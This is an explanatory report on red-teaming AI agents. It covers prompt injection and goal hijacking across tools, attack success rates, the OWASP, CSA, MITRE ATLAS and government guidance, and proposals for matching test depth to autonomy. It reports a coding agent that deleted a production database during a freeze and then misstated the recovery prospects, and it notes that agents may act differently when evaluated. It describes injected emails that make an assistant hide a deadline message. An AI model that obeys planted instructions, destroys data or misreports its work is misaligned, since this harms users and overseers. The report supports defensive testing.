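# Adversarial testing of AI agents: goal hijacking, prompt injection across tools, and how deep to test at each level of autonomy

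## Agents, prompt injection and why functional tests miss it

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a mailbox, a web browser or a command line, which chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal. Much of what it reads, including incoming email, web pages and comments on shared code, is written by strangers to its user. Some of it may contain a prompt injection, meaning text that makes a model follow instructions its developer or user did not intend. Because the agent has permission to act, it may then send, delete or buy things on a stranger's behalf. In adversarial testing, or red teaming, someone deliberately tries to make the system do harm or exceed its authority. Functional validation checks that an agent does its intended job on ordinary input, so an agent can pass every functional test and still be easy to turn against its user.

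### How an agent works

Every agent runs on a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the one in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The program around the model first assembles a prompt from standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the user's request. The model receives the prompt as one sequence of tokens (numbers that stand for fragments of text) and produces more tokens, which form either a final reply or a request for a tool call. If the model requests a call, the program runs it, appends the output to the prompt and submits the longer prompt to the model. This repeats, possibly hundreds of times, until the model replies to the user instead of requesting another call. The sequence of calls is a tool chain, and the output of one call can affect the next. When the user writes again, the new prompt includes the earlier messages and tool calls, so a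 sentence from an early tool result can still affect a much later action.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, a public attack competition. A user asks an email assistant to check for urgent messages. The mail tool returns the contents of the inbox, including a message about a contract deadline and what looks like a marketing email. An attacker wrote the marketing email, and its body tells the assistant to mark the deadline message as read and leave it out of the summary. In the successful attack that the paper illustrates, the model requests the call that marks the message as read, then writes an unremarkable summary of the other mail, which gives the user no reason to look for the deadline.

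### Instructions and data in one stream

Both the attacker's sentences and the genuine message reached the model as tool output in the prompt. In the interface that Codex uses, each message has a role (system, developer, user or assistant, from highest to lowest priority). Bolin explains that the role indicates how much weight the content should have, but this weight is only a matter of degree. The underlying reason, David C explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (UK National Cyber Security Centre, December 2025), is that a language model predicts the next token from the text so far, and nothing in that process separates instructions from data.

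David C's title compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an old weakness of websites. SQL is a language for querying databases. In an SQL injection, the attacker types part of a command into a field such as the username, and a carelessly written program pastes it into its own query. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the data to the database separately so that the data can never run as a command. Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, hoped for something similar in language models, with one slot for instructions and others for data. A reader soon pointed out that one GPT-3 model already had two such slots and still followed instructions placed in the data slot. By April 2023, Willison thought the idea extremely difficult, if not impossible, to implement on the current architecture.

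David C prefers another comparison, the "confused deputy", a privileged component that a less privileged party induces to act for it. The email assistant fits this description because it has permission to change the mailbox, and the sender of the marketing email, who does not, gets it to make the change. Engineers can fix a classical confused deputy, but David C argues that language models are "inherently confusable" and that designers can only reduce the likelihood and impact of an attack. This argument is based on how the models work and does not imply that most attacks succeed. Models differ widely in how often they give way. The argument does imply that resistance is a matter of degree, so a tester can infer little about the next attack from one that was blocked.

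### Injection as the means, hijacking as the result

Willison proposed the name "prompt injection" on 12 September 2022, a day after Riley Goodside showed that text submitted for translation could make GPT-3 abandon the translation. In a direct injection like this, the attacker types to the model. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, introduced indirect injection, in which the attacker plants text in material that a model will later read, such as web pages that a search brings up, emails sent to an assistant, or code that a completion tool draws on. An indirect injection reaches someone else's session, whereas Greshake and colleagues observed that people had until then mostly attacked their own. The user in such an attack has done nothing wrong, as Dziemian (2026) points out in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*. In the email example,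 the attacker needs only the user's address, not access to the assistant.

A successful injection can cause goal hijacking, in which the agent pursues the attacker's goal instead of, or alongside, the user's. *Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks* (2023) credits the term to Perez and Ribeiro, who in 2022 described both goal hijacking and prompt leaking, in which the attacker tries to see the application's hidden instructions. *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024) adds that both can result from direct or indirect injection. In the email assistant example, the injection is indirect, and the hijacked assistant pursues the attacker's goal while still summarising the inbox for the user. If the model had ignored the planted text, the injection attempt would not have led to hijacking.

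Official sources use these terms less consistently. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* treats "agent hijacking" as a type of indirect prompt injection, so one term covers both the means and the result. (CAISI is the AI testing centre at NIST, the US standards institute; by October 2026 its name was CAISSI.) OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes ranked lists of software risks, separates the two. Its 2026 list for agents includes Agent Goal Hijack, which, according to the security company Aikido, covers an attacker using malicious text to alter an agent's objectives or decision path. NeuralTrust, another security company, reports that OWASP maps this entry to two in its older list for language-model applications, prompt injection and excessive agency. Pairing them makes sense because an injected instruction does little damage to a system that cannot act.

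### Misbehaviour with no attacker

Agents also do harm that nobody instructed. The security company Cycode describes two incidents from 2025 in its guide *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*. In one, a single crafted email extracted corporate data from Microsoft 365 Copilot without the user clicking on anything. In the other, a coding agent wiped a production database while a freeze on code changes was in force, and afterwards gave its user false information about the chances of restoring the data. Only the Copilot case is a hijacking. No third party was behind the database deletion, so searching the coding agent's inputs for planted text would not have revealed the cause.

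Some failures fall between prompt injection and an agent's own misbehavior. Greshake and colleagues mention early incidents in which Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot, turned hostile after retrieving ordinary web text that no one had written to provoke it. A tester can usually separate the causes with a control run that uses the same task and inbox without the attacker's words. If the assistant still marks the deadline message as read, the fault lies in the agent, and the injection test exposed it only by chance. The two problems share some remedies, since an assistant without permission to alter messages cannot hide one for any reason. But they need different tests, because an attack suite samples what attackers might write and provides almost no evidence of how an agent behaves under pressure from a difficult but honest task.

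### What a functional test sees

A development team might validate the email assistant by filling a test inbox with typical messages, some urgent and some not, asking the assistant to summarise the urgent ones, and comparing the summary with the expected answer. The assistant passes because it does this job well. But the test inbox contains no hostile email, so the test doesn't show how the assistant would respond to one.

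Adding a hostile email to the inbox would not be enough if the team kept grading the same way. The hijacked assistant returns a fluent, plausible summary with no error message, so a grader who looks only at the quality of the reply would find nothing wrong. An expected-answer check would catch the missing deadline, but other attacks leave the reply looking complete. In a shopping scenario from the same competition, a user asks for a five-star product review, and the hijacked agent posts a one-star review and reports that the five-star one is up. Checking which tools the agent used might not help either, because Dziemian and colleagues chose harmful actions that belong to the work the agent is already doing. An email assistant, for example, routinely marks messages as read.

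An adversarial test therefore needs four things that the functional test lacks:

- an attacker, with stated knowledge and a stated aim;
- an entry point, meaning a place in the agent's input where that attacker could plausibly write, such as the body of an incoming email;
- a forbidden action, specific enough to recognise in a log, such as marking this particular message as read;
- a check on the agent's actions as well as on its reply.

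The agent still has the user's legitimate task during an attack. CAISI includes a "user task" and an "injection task" in one scenario, and counts the agent as hijacked if it completes the injection task.

Dziemian and colleagues checked the agent's actions and its reply separately. A program compared the agent's tool calls with the forbidden one, and a language model scored the visible reply from 0 to 10 on criteria such as whether it concealed the attack. Of the 41 scenarios, 32 used both checks, seven used only the action check and two used only the reply check. One of their worked cases shows why the reply is poor evidence by itself. An agent buying coffee found a planted note urging it to pick a larger pack, ignored the note and bought what the user wanted. Its reply met the concealment criteria because there was nothing to conceal, so only the record of actions distinguished this clean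 run from a compromised one.

### Stating what a test measured

A threat model describes what the attacker knows, can change and wants. In the email scenario, the attacker can change part of one message. The attacker knows the whole conversation so far and the exact tool call to aim for, and has seen which tools the agent used earlier, though not their full definitions. Dziemian and colleagues concede this is more than a real attacker would usually know, and describe their results as an upper bound on vulnerability within a single turn. That seems right for the attacker's knowledge but less certain for skill, because the participants ranged from novices to experts, and an average over all of them may understate the vulnerability of a model attacked only by experts.

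The attack success rate is the share of either attack attempts or test cases in which the attacker's goal is reached, and a figure is hard to interpret without knowing which. The competition recorded 271,588 attempts, of which participants submitted 67,634 for judging and 8,648 succeeded, or about 3% of attempts and 13% of submissions. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant of the 13 models, which date from 2025, succeeded in 0.5% of attempts, yet at least one worked in 13 of the 37 scenarios counted. The definition of success matters as much as the denominator. The check for the harmful action found it in roughly 16% of attempts on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the published rate is 8.5% because an attack counted only if the reply also met the criteria. The excluded attempts may still matter to a user, for example if a message about a deadline has disappeared from the unread mail. Repeating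 an attack can also raise the rate. When CAISI tried each of five injection tasks 25 times on a model from 2024, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%.

In an adaptive attack, the attacker revises the attack in response to how the target behaves, rather than choosing one from a fixed list. Participants in *LLMail-Inject* (2025), a public challenge built around another email assistant, did this against several defences. CAISI measured how much adaptation can help an attacker. On the same 2024 model, Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the strongest attack already in the test suite succeeded in 11% of cases. New attacks that red teamers wrote for that model succeeded in 81%, on user tasks they had not used while developing them. The model is long superseded, but a low score against a fixed list still does not show how an agent would fare against someone who keeps trying.

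The depth of a test depends on how much effort goes into the attacks, how realistic the setting is and how many entry points it covers. Replaying a dozen known attack emails against a simulated inbox is a shallow test. *LivePI* (Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban, 2026) is more realistic and covers more entry points. It uses a production-like set-up in which hostile text can arrive by email, downloaded file, web page, code repository or group chat.

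### Autonomy tiers and zones

How deeply to test an agent depends partly on its autonomy tier, a level on a scale of how much an agent may do without a person directing or approving it. Several such scales exist. An email assistant that only proposes changes is on a lower tier than one that makes changes and reports them afterwards. On the lower tier, the user would at least see a request to mark the deadline message as read.

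It also depends on where the agent runs and whose permissions it holds, which together make up its zone. There are three:

- **Code repository.** The agent runs inside a project's automation, for instance to review proposed changes. Outsiders can often write to the comments and descriptions it reads, and it may hold the project's own credentials.
- **Cloud service.** The agent runs on a provider's servers and acts through the accounts and company data connected to it. An email assistant built into an office suite belongs here.
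- **Endpoint.** The agent runs on a user's own computer. Mondoo, a security company, notes that a coding agent running without restrictions in a developer's session can reach any access keys and cloud credentials stored on the disk.

The same product can appear in more than one zone. Codex has local and cloud versions built on the same loop, and Bolin notes that the local version's sandbox, which restricts file and network access, covers only the shell tool that Codex provides. Tools that the user connects from elsewhere have to enforce their own limits. A test result from one zone may therefore not hold in another, even for an identical model. Zenity also holds that cloud assistants, engineering pipelines and coding agents on devices each have their own threat model, though it sells security for agents and so has an interest in making this claim. The terms vary between documents. *Zones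 and Tiers*, a governance framework for agents, uses "zone" for a level of risk and "tier" for the stage from development to production, so comparing documents requires checking their definitions first.

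## What published guidance says adversarial tests should cover

Several groups have published lists of what can go wrong with an agent, and a tester can use them to choose which attackers, entry points and forbidden actions to test. The lists are expert judgement based on incidents, published research and comments from colleagues, not on trials showing which tests find the most faults, so it helps to know how each group compiled its list.

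### OWASP's ten risks

OWASP released its Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025. It credits hundreds of contributors and a review board with members from NIST, Microsoft's AI red team, the Alan Turing Institute and several companies. The launch post presents all ten risks as having already happened, but it names no incident for four of them: identity abuse, communication between agents, cascading failures and the exploitation of human trust.

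The table briefly describes each risk, based on OWASP's post and a summary by Auth0, a company that sells identity software. The last column adds what testers would need to observe for each risk.

| Entry | Risk | What a test would observe |
|---|---|---|
| Agent goal hijack | Hidden instructions redirect the agent | Whether the agent makes a tool call that serves the attacker |
| Tool misuse | The agent puts a legitimate tool to destructive use | Whether a permitted tool receives a harmful request |
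| Identity and privilege abuse | Leaked credentials carry the agent beyond its intended scope | Whether an action succeeds that the user had no right to take |
| Supply chain vulnerabilities | Someone has poisoned a component that the agent loads while running | Whether the agent uses the altered component, and whether anyone notices |
| Unexpected code execution | The agent runs a command that gives an attacker control of the system | Whether code from the agent runs outside its sandbox |
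| Memory and context poisoning | Planted data affects later decisions | Whether the agent acts differently in a new session |
| Insecure communication between agents | An attacker forges or intercepts messages | Whether an agent obeys a message with a false sender |
| Cascading failures | One fault spreads through connected agents | How many systems act on a single planted error |
| Human-agent trust exploitation | A persuasive explanation wins approval for a harmful action | Whether real reviewers approve the action |
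| Rogue agents | The agent leaves its scope or conceals what it does | Whether the action log departs from the task and from the agent's own account |

These tests need different set-ups. Running the email assistant from the previous section once in a simulated inbox could provide evidence on goal hijacking and tool misuse. Testing whether a planted memory survives into a later session requires a second session, and testing human trust requires human participants.

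The entries also overlap. A hostile email that makes an assistant forward confidential files is both a goal hijack and a misuse of the mail tool, so blocking it doesn't show resistance to two separate attacks. Auth0 describes rogue agents as compromised agents, but OWASP's example is the Replit case, in which a coding agent deleted a production database with no attacker involved. Tests for rogue agents therefore need some runs without any planted text.

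### The Cloud Security Alliance's test procedures

The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), a non-profit, gives more detail on how to test. A CSA working group published the Agentic AI Red Teaming Guide in August 2025, in collaboration with the OWASP AI Exchange. An online summary, *Agentic AI Red Teaming Guide (CSA)*, lists the guide's twelve threat categories, each with requirements, numbered sub-tests and steps for the tester.

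Seven of the categories cover ground close to OWASP's list:

- authorisation and control hijacking;
- goal and instruction manipulation;
- knowledge base poisoning;
- memory and context manipulation;
- orchestration and multi-agent exploitation;
- supply chain and dependency attacks;
- impact chain and blast radius, meaning how far damage spreads from one compromised agent.

The other five have no separate entry in OWASP's ten:

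- "checker-out-of-the-loop", in which the person or program supposed to check the agent is unavailable;
- interaction with critical systems, including physical equipment;
- exploitation of hallucinations, the model's confident falsehoods;
- exhaustion of computing resources or services;
- untraceability, when investigators cannot reconstruct who or what caused an action.

Testing has four phases. In preparation, the team defines scenarios and builds an isolated environment. In execution, it runs the tests step by step and captures logs. In analysis, it ranks the weaknesses by severity, and in reporting, it recommends fixes.

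Some of the steps are specific. To test a missing checker, the team simulates a breach of an operating limit, such as an aviation limit, and measures how quickly the agent detects and reports that no human is available. To test hallucinations, the team plants a fabricated result from an earlier step and traces whether later agents accept it. To test blast radius, the team deliberately compromises an agent and uses its credentials to try to reach connected systems. Only the hallucination test is mainly a test of how a model handles text. The missing-checker test also depends on the alarms around the agent, and the blast-radius test depends on access controls that would matter just as much if a person had stolen the credentials.

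The guide's suggested metrics are equally broad. They include the percentage of attempts that succeed, the time taken to detect and block unauthorised access, the time to containment and the number of malicious actions that nobody noticed. An organisation whose model resists most attacks could do well on the first metric and still take days to notice an attack that succeeded.

The guide leaves out threat modelling, which CSA covers in a separate framework called MAESTRO. A team that uses only the guide gets test procedures but isn't told who the attacker is or what that attacker can reach. It could waste time on irrelevant tests, such as checking physical safety interlocks for an assistant that only reads mail.

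### What PyRIT automates

Testing twelve categories by hand, each with several sub-tests, is a lot of work. Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2026), another joint project with the OWASP AI Exchange, examined whether PyRIT, Microsoft's open-source toolkit for attacking generative AI systems, could automate it. A dataset supplies attack prompts, and a component called an orchestrator sends them to the target. A scorer then judges each response, and a database stores the exchange. In the adaptive mode, an attacking model rewrites its prompt after each refusal and tries again.

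The evaluators found that PyRIT handles this cycle well. It can run thousands of prompts in parallel, hold long adversarial conversations, and repeat the same tests whenever developers update a model. They rated its coverage at more than 95% for core red-teaming work, 80% for prompt-level agent tests, and 40% for validating the agent as a system. These figures describe how much of the testing work the tool can do, not the share of an agent's faults it would find.

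The third figure is low because PyRIT can observe the model's replies but not its tool calls, the agent's internal state or messages among several agents. Cloud Security Alliance's *Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2026), a follow-up article, gives the example of an agent that announces it will disable a firewall. PyRIT can score the announcement as a failure, but it cannot tell whether the agent called the firewall. Missing a successful attack is a more worrying error in a test of hijacking. In the competition Dziemian and colleagues ran, successful attacks left the user with an innocent-looking reply, which a tool that scores only replies would pass.

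Permission tests raise the same difficulty. The evaluation describes tests in which PyRIT tries to make an agent keep the privileges of a temporary role, and recommends using its logs to check that boundaries hold. But the evaluators explain elsewhere that the roles and permissions in these tests are simulated and that the system does not enforce them. A pass therefore means only that the model did not comply with the attempt. It doesn't show whether the database would have refused the request, which may matter more in a real attack.

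The sample prompts in the follow-up article also come from someone talking to the agent directly, for instance to demand administrator rights. To test an indirect injection with PyRIT, a team would have to build a mailbox, place the injected text in it and record the tool calls.

Automated testing still requires skill. PyRIT has no official library of attack patterns, and many established models refuse to write attacks, so a specialist has to choose the attacking and scoring models and keep the prompts current. CSA recommends using PyRIT to produce many attack attempts, recording the agent's tool calls separately, and comparing that record with what the model said.

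### Catalogues of attack techniques

OWASP and CSA organise their lists mostly around failures. Two other bodies catalogue what attackers do, which is closer to what testers need for a threat model.

NIST published *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), the draft of SP 2400-102 E2026, on 9 November 2026, with comments open until 18 December. The draft classifies attacks by the type of machine learning, the stage of the system's life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The previous edition (Vassilev, 2025) appeared in March 2025. According to a NIST bulletin (2026), the new one focuses on attacks on agents, has a separate index for them, and draws on a literature review, conversations with experts and NIST's own research. (The bulletin calls agents "agentic SI systems"; SI stands for "super intelligence", the term US agencies now use for AI.) NIST intends the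 taxonomy to inform later standards and practice guides. Testers who use its terms can state exactly what their attackers knew, which would make their success rates easier to compare.

MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a knowledge base of techniques that attackers use against AI systems, with mitigations and case studies. Its first entries on agents came largely from the vendor Zenity, which says it adapted 14 techniques and sub-techniques from its own matrix of agent attacks in 2025. An industry project whose members included Microsoft, CrowdStrike and JPMorganChase also contributed more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies, Cunningham and Dotter (2026) report in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*. They also report that ATLAS is now updated monthly.

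*AI agent security*, by the security company Vectra AI, counts 29 agent-specific entries among the 178 techniques and sub-techniques in the August 2026 release of ATLAS. The count is based mainly on whether "agent" appears in an entry's name, so it leaves out more general techniques that also apply to agents. ATLAS's entries are often more specific than OWASP's. For example, ATLAS separates poisoned memory, which persists, from a poisoned conversation thread, which does not. It also has an entry for attackers who probe an agent to learn its tools, a preparatory step that OWASP's list would cover only through the damage that followed.

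Tool poisoning shows why the detail helps. MITRE D3FEND's *AI Agent Tool Poisoning* defines it as compromising a benign tool that the agent already uses to keep long-term influence over the agent. The August release divides it by whether the attacker corrupts the tool's description, its code, or the response it returns while running. Vectra AI suggests a different sign for each. A description might change with no new version number, a familiar tool might start contacting new destinations, or returned data might contain instructions. If a tester swaps in a misleading description and the agent ignores it, the tester still doesn't know how the agent handles corrupted code or responses.

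Teams can also use ATLAS to decide what to test first. MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) introduced three levels of evidence for techniques: feasible, demonstrated and realized. In *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*, Sundar (2026) describes how MITRE mapped incidents involving OpenClaw, an agent that can act without continuous human oversight, to find "chokepoint" techniques that attackers rely on. Testing those first makes sense if new attacks resemble the reported ones, but a catalogue built from cases will lag behind attacks that nobody has detected or disclosed.

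### What governments advise

Australia's national cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) wrote *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) with five cyber agencies from Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US. The guidance illustrates each class of risk with an invented scenario and presents no test results, so its authority comes from the agencies' experience.

The agencies say that, before release, developers should derive test scenarios from threat models, run red-team exercises in a sandbox, and include tests with several agents or with components made to fail. Developers should also sample several responses to the same prompt, because a single run may not reveal everything an agent can do. The agencies also recommend evaluating agents at different levels of autonomy and with different tools and access. Once an agent is in use, operators should repeat penetration tests and red-team exercises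 aimed at agent behaviour, and regularly assess whether the agent can get around its filters, monitors and human approvals.

The agencies warn that results from existing evaluations may change after a minor rewording, vary by scenario and reflect real conditions only in part. They write that these gaps can make reliable validation "nearly impossible". Agents may also behave differently when under evaluation. The agencies therefore advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and to extend access in stages. On this view, a good red-team result would not by itself justify giving an agent access to a critical system.

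The agencies recommend OWASP and ATLAS for threat modelling, but caution that OWASP's 2025 list and ATLAS focus on language models and may miss attacks unique to agents. This criticism was already becoming outdated when it was published, because OWASP had released a separate list for agents, which the agencies include in their further reading, and ATLAS had added its first agent techniques. The warning still applies to teams that test against the older OWASP list.

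*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), a later and narrower US document from NIST, NSA and CISA, covers incidents during training and evaluation in which an agent acts without direction from its operator or an attacker. This definition excludes hijacking.

### Where the documents agree

In the table below, "no" means a subject has no entry or category of its own, though the text may mention it. The ATLAS column uses the 29 entries that Vectra AI counted.

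| Subject | OWASP agent list | CSA guide | ATLAS agent entries | Joint government guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulated goals or instructions | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Misused permissions or credentials | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Compromised tools or components | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Poisoned memory | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Messages between agents | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Exhausted resources | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
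| Actions that are hard to trace | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| People persuaded to approve harm | Yes | Partly | No | Partly |

The first three rows are a reasonable minimum for any agent that reads outside material and calls tools. The four columns agree on them, but this is weaker evidence than it appears, because the same people and organisations helped to write several of the documents, which could therefore share blind spots as well as good ideas. Apostol Vassilev of NIST is an author of the NIST draft and sat on OWASP's review board. Zenity's chief technology officer also sat on that board, and Zenity supplied ATLAS with agent techniques. OWASP's AI Exchange worked on the CSA guide, and the six agencies refer readers to both OWASP and ATLAS.

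Teams also have to design much of the test themselves, even when the sources agree on a risk. Suppose a team is testing whether the email assistant resists memory poisoning. OWASP identifies the failure to look for, and because ATLAS distinguishes memory from thread, the team knows to open a new session before checking. The team must still decide that the attacker is an outside sender, that the entry point is the body of a message, and that the forbidden action is, for example, forwarding a contract to an unknown address. It needs a log of tool calls from the later session and a control run with a harmless message. It must also choose how often to repeat the attack, whether the attacker may revise it after a failure, and what success rate would stop the release. The joint guidance sets no figure for any of these.

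### Do checklists reward coverage on paper?

A team could try one weak attack for each of OWASP's ten entries, see ten refusals and report full coverage. It has incentives to do so, because OWASP launched the list with an adoption challenge that offers recognition and certification, and buyers can compare vendors more easily by asking whether they tested for all ten than by reading descriptions of the attacks. The sample output in CSA's PyRIT evaluation has the same weakness, since it gives a threat category, one test prompt and a yes or no for whether PyRIT found a vulnerability. But CSA warns in its follow-up article that one refusal does not prove resilience, and the model that CAISI tested usually resisted known attacks, while new ones usually succeeded.

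The consultancy Thoughtworks says in *MITRE ATLAS* (2026) that, in its experience, teams without a shared vocabulary often overlook security risks or reduce them to a checkbox exercise, and that ATLAS helps by supporting threat modelling. It gives no figures, but it is easy to believe that such teams overlook risks. The team that validated the email assistant on an inbox of harmless messages had no reason to think of a second session or a forged message from another agent. It would have found both on a list of attacks, and marking any it skipped as "not tested" would have shown readers the gap.

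The objection therefore applies more to how teams report results than to the lists themselves. A reader learns little from a tick beside "memory poisoning". An entry is much harder to fill in without testing if it has to include the attacker's knowledge, the entry point, the number of attempts, whether the attacks were adaptive and how many succeeded. Readers can also see from such an entry whether a team attacked one risk for a week and another for ten minutes.

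Even an honestly completed list goes out of date as attackers find new techniques and developers change models and tools. In June 2026, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof that extends the logic of Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI, and presented it as support for continuously monitoring and updating the security of AI systems. Monthly ATLAS releases give testers new techniques to try, and testers have to retest a system they tested last year to learn whether it resists them.

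## Proposals for matching test depth to an agent's autonomy

The joint government guidance recommends evaluating agents at different levels of autonomy. Following this advice requires a scale of autonomy and a rule that links each level to some kind or amount of testing. Several groups have published scales, but most attach controls to the levels, such as approval steps and monitoring, and include little about testing. None specifies how many attacks to try at a given level or what attack success rate should stop a release.

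The scales are easier to compare using one example, a coding agent that works on a software project open to public contributions. The agent reads issues (bug reports and requests that anyone can post), writes a fix, and opens a pull request (a proposed change to the project's code). A person then reviews the pull request and decides whether to merge it.

### What each scale measures

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as how far a developer has designed an agent to work without its user. They name their five levels after the role that remains for the user:

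- L1, operator: the user plans the work, and the agent helps on request.
- L2, collaborator: both plan and carry out tasks, and the user can take over the agent's work at any time.
- L3, consultant: the agent leads and asks the user for preferences and expert advice. The user can request changes but may have no way to take control.
- L4, approver: the agent contacts the user only when it is stuck, needs something like a password, or wants approval for a consequential action.
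- L5, observer: the user can read the logs and press an emergency off-switch, but has no other influence.

These labels describe the human's role. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions, includes an older scale by Morris and colleagues whose labels describe the AI's role. On that scale, a "consultant" is an AI that contributes when a person calls on it, and the level is one below "collaborator". On the newer scale, the consultant is the human, and the level is above "collaborator".

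Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design choice. A developer can build an agent at any of the five levels using the same model, tools and environment. They use a separate term, agency, for the range of actions an agent can take. An agent that can only use a calculator but runs all day unsupervised has high autonomy and low agency.

Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, make a similar distinction for use inside ExxonMobil, where they work. They rate what a system can do from C1 to C5, and what the organisation permits it to do from A1 to A5. At A1, a person calls the agent for single tasks. At A2, it gives advice, and people carry out every action. At A3, it acts under supervision, and each action needs approval, a way to reverse it, or some other mitigation. At A4, people set goals and limits in advance and no longer approve individual actions,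 some of which may be irreversible. At A5, people set only policies, and the agent makes operational decisions within them.

A system's capability sets a ceiling on its autonomy, so a C4 system can have at most A4. The reviewers then ask whether the organisation can accept the risk, and lower the autonomy level if it can't. If the risk is too high even at A1, the team has to redesign the application. Zheng and colleagues describe two systems that their company runs one level below the ceiling. One finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It could work at A4, but the company keeps it at A3 because an unsupervised repair could corrupt other data. The other advises engineers on oil wells and stays at A2, partly because nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment once the equipment is underground.

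*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) makes autonomy one part of a wider risk score. An assessor rates the agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, including autonomy, the actions it may take, the number of systems it reaches, how far damage could spread, reversibility and the sensitivity of its data. The assessor also picks one of the five user roles. A single score of 3, or the role of observer, puts the agent in Tier 3, the highest. Tier 1 requires a score of 1 on every dimension. Liu and colleagues chose this rule so that averaging in many low scores could not hide one serious risk. Their example decision-support tool has an average score of only 1.42, but it is in Tier 3 because such tools may handle regulated data, such as medical records.

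Wang, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *MI9*, developed a numerical index at the bank Barclays. Their Agency-Risk Index has three dimensions: autonomy, adaptability (how far the agent changes its behaviour in response to feedback) and continuity (how much it retains between sessions). Each dimension has four criteria, and an assessor scores each criterion from 0 to 3. If A, D and C are the total scores for the three dimensions, the index is

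ARI = 1/3 × (A/12 + D/12 + C/12)

The result lies between 0 and 1. Agents scoring up to 0.25 have "basic agency", those up to 0.50 are "semi-agentic", those up to 0.75 are "highly capable", and the rest are "fully agentic". Wang and colleagues weight the dimensions equally because, in their view, each calls for a different kind of oversight. Since every dimension has four criteria, all twelve criteria also have equal weight, and the index is the total score divided by 36. Only one criterion, decision authority, directly measures whether a person must approve what the agent does. Raising it from 0 (a person approves everything) to 3 (the agent reports afterwards) adds 3/36, or about 0.08, which is a third of the width of a band.

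Two technology companies have published scales for their customers and developers. *The Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix*, from Amazon's cloud business AWS, has four scopes, which combine autonomy with agency. AWS illustrates them with a calendar assistant. In Scope 1 the assistant finds free times and the user books the meeting. In Scope 2 it sends the invitation once the user approves, and in Scope 3 it books the best slot without asking for approval. In Scope 4 the assistant acts without a request. It learns from a summary of one meeting that six people agreed to another, and arranges it.

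NVIDIA's *Agentic Autonomy Levels and Security* classifies systems by what determines the path through the program, rather than by the user's role. A Level 0 system makes one call to one model. Level 1 follows a fixed sequence of calls, and Level 2 lets the model choose among branches that developers can list in advance. At Level 3 the model freely chooses which tools to call, revises its plan and can repeat steps, so the number of possible paths grows exponentially with the number of calls. With five tools available at each step, there are 5¹⁰, or nearly ten million, possible sequences of ten calls.

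There are also scales for particular fields. *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026), for example, defines levels AL0 to AL4 by how people and AI divide four kinds of authority. Singapore's approach is less formal. In a framework the government launched at Davos on 22 January 2026, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) tells organisations that the risk of an agent's actions depends on factors such as their scope, their reversibility and the agent's level of autonomy. The government's announcement, MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), describes the framework as the first comprehensive guide of its kind for enterprises.

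### What testing the schemes ask for

Feng and colleagues come closest to linking autonomy with testing, but only in one sentence. They suggest that L4 and L5 agents "may be subject to more rigorous evaluation" of the components that plan over long periods, while developers of L2 and L3 agents may concentrate on the components that decide when and how to consult the user. The suggestion covers what to examine but not how much to test. It would still affect a red team's plan. For an L3 coding agent, the team could check whether text planted in an issue stops the agent from asking a question it would normally ask. An L5 agent doesn't ask the user questions, so the team would look for changes to its plan over many steps.

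They also propose autonomy certificates. A developer would give a working agent to an outside body, such as a government institute, a non-profit or a company, with an "autonomy case" (evidence that the agent stays at or below a given level of autonomy). The outside body would run its own private evaluations before issuing a certificate. If the developer later added a tool or moved the agent to a new environment, the agent would need a new certificate, though the process might be faster for a small change.

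Such a certificate would be useful but limited evidence about hijacking. Feng and colleagues suggest that a developer could cite an L3 certificate in a safety argument as evidence that the agent will consult its user before acting. That argument fails if a hostile web page can make the agent skip the consultation, and the proposal does not require the outside body to test for this.

The evaluation method that Feng and colleagues sketch also has no attacker. The agent first attempts a set of tasks without help, and a user then becomes more involved until the agent reaches a chosen pass rate. The agent's autonomy level is based on the least involvement it needs to reach that rate. An agent may fail without help because its developer made it wait for approval, or because it isn't good enough at the task, so the result partly measures ability, which Feng and colleagues wanted to keep separate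 from autonomy.

Liu and colleagues include outside testing only in Tier 3, the highest tier of ARC, where controls include third-party validation, continuous monitoring, reports to regulators and possibly board approval. They do not say what the validator should attack or what result would be good enough. Tier 2 controls include kill switches, limits on behaviour and closer monitoring, while Tier 1 controls include documentation, audit logs and basic human oversight. Under ARC, users should reassess an agent whenever its capabilities, tools or deployment change, but reassessment means scoring the agent again, which a team could do without running any attacks.

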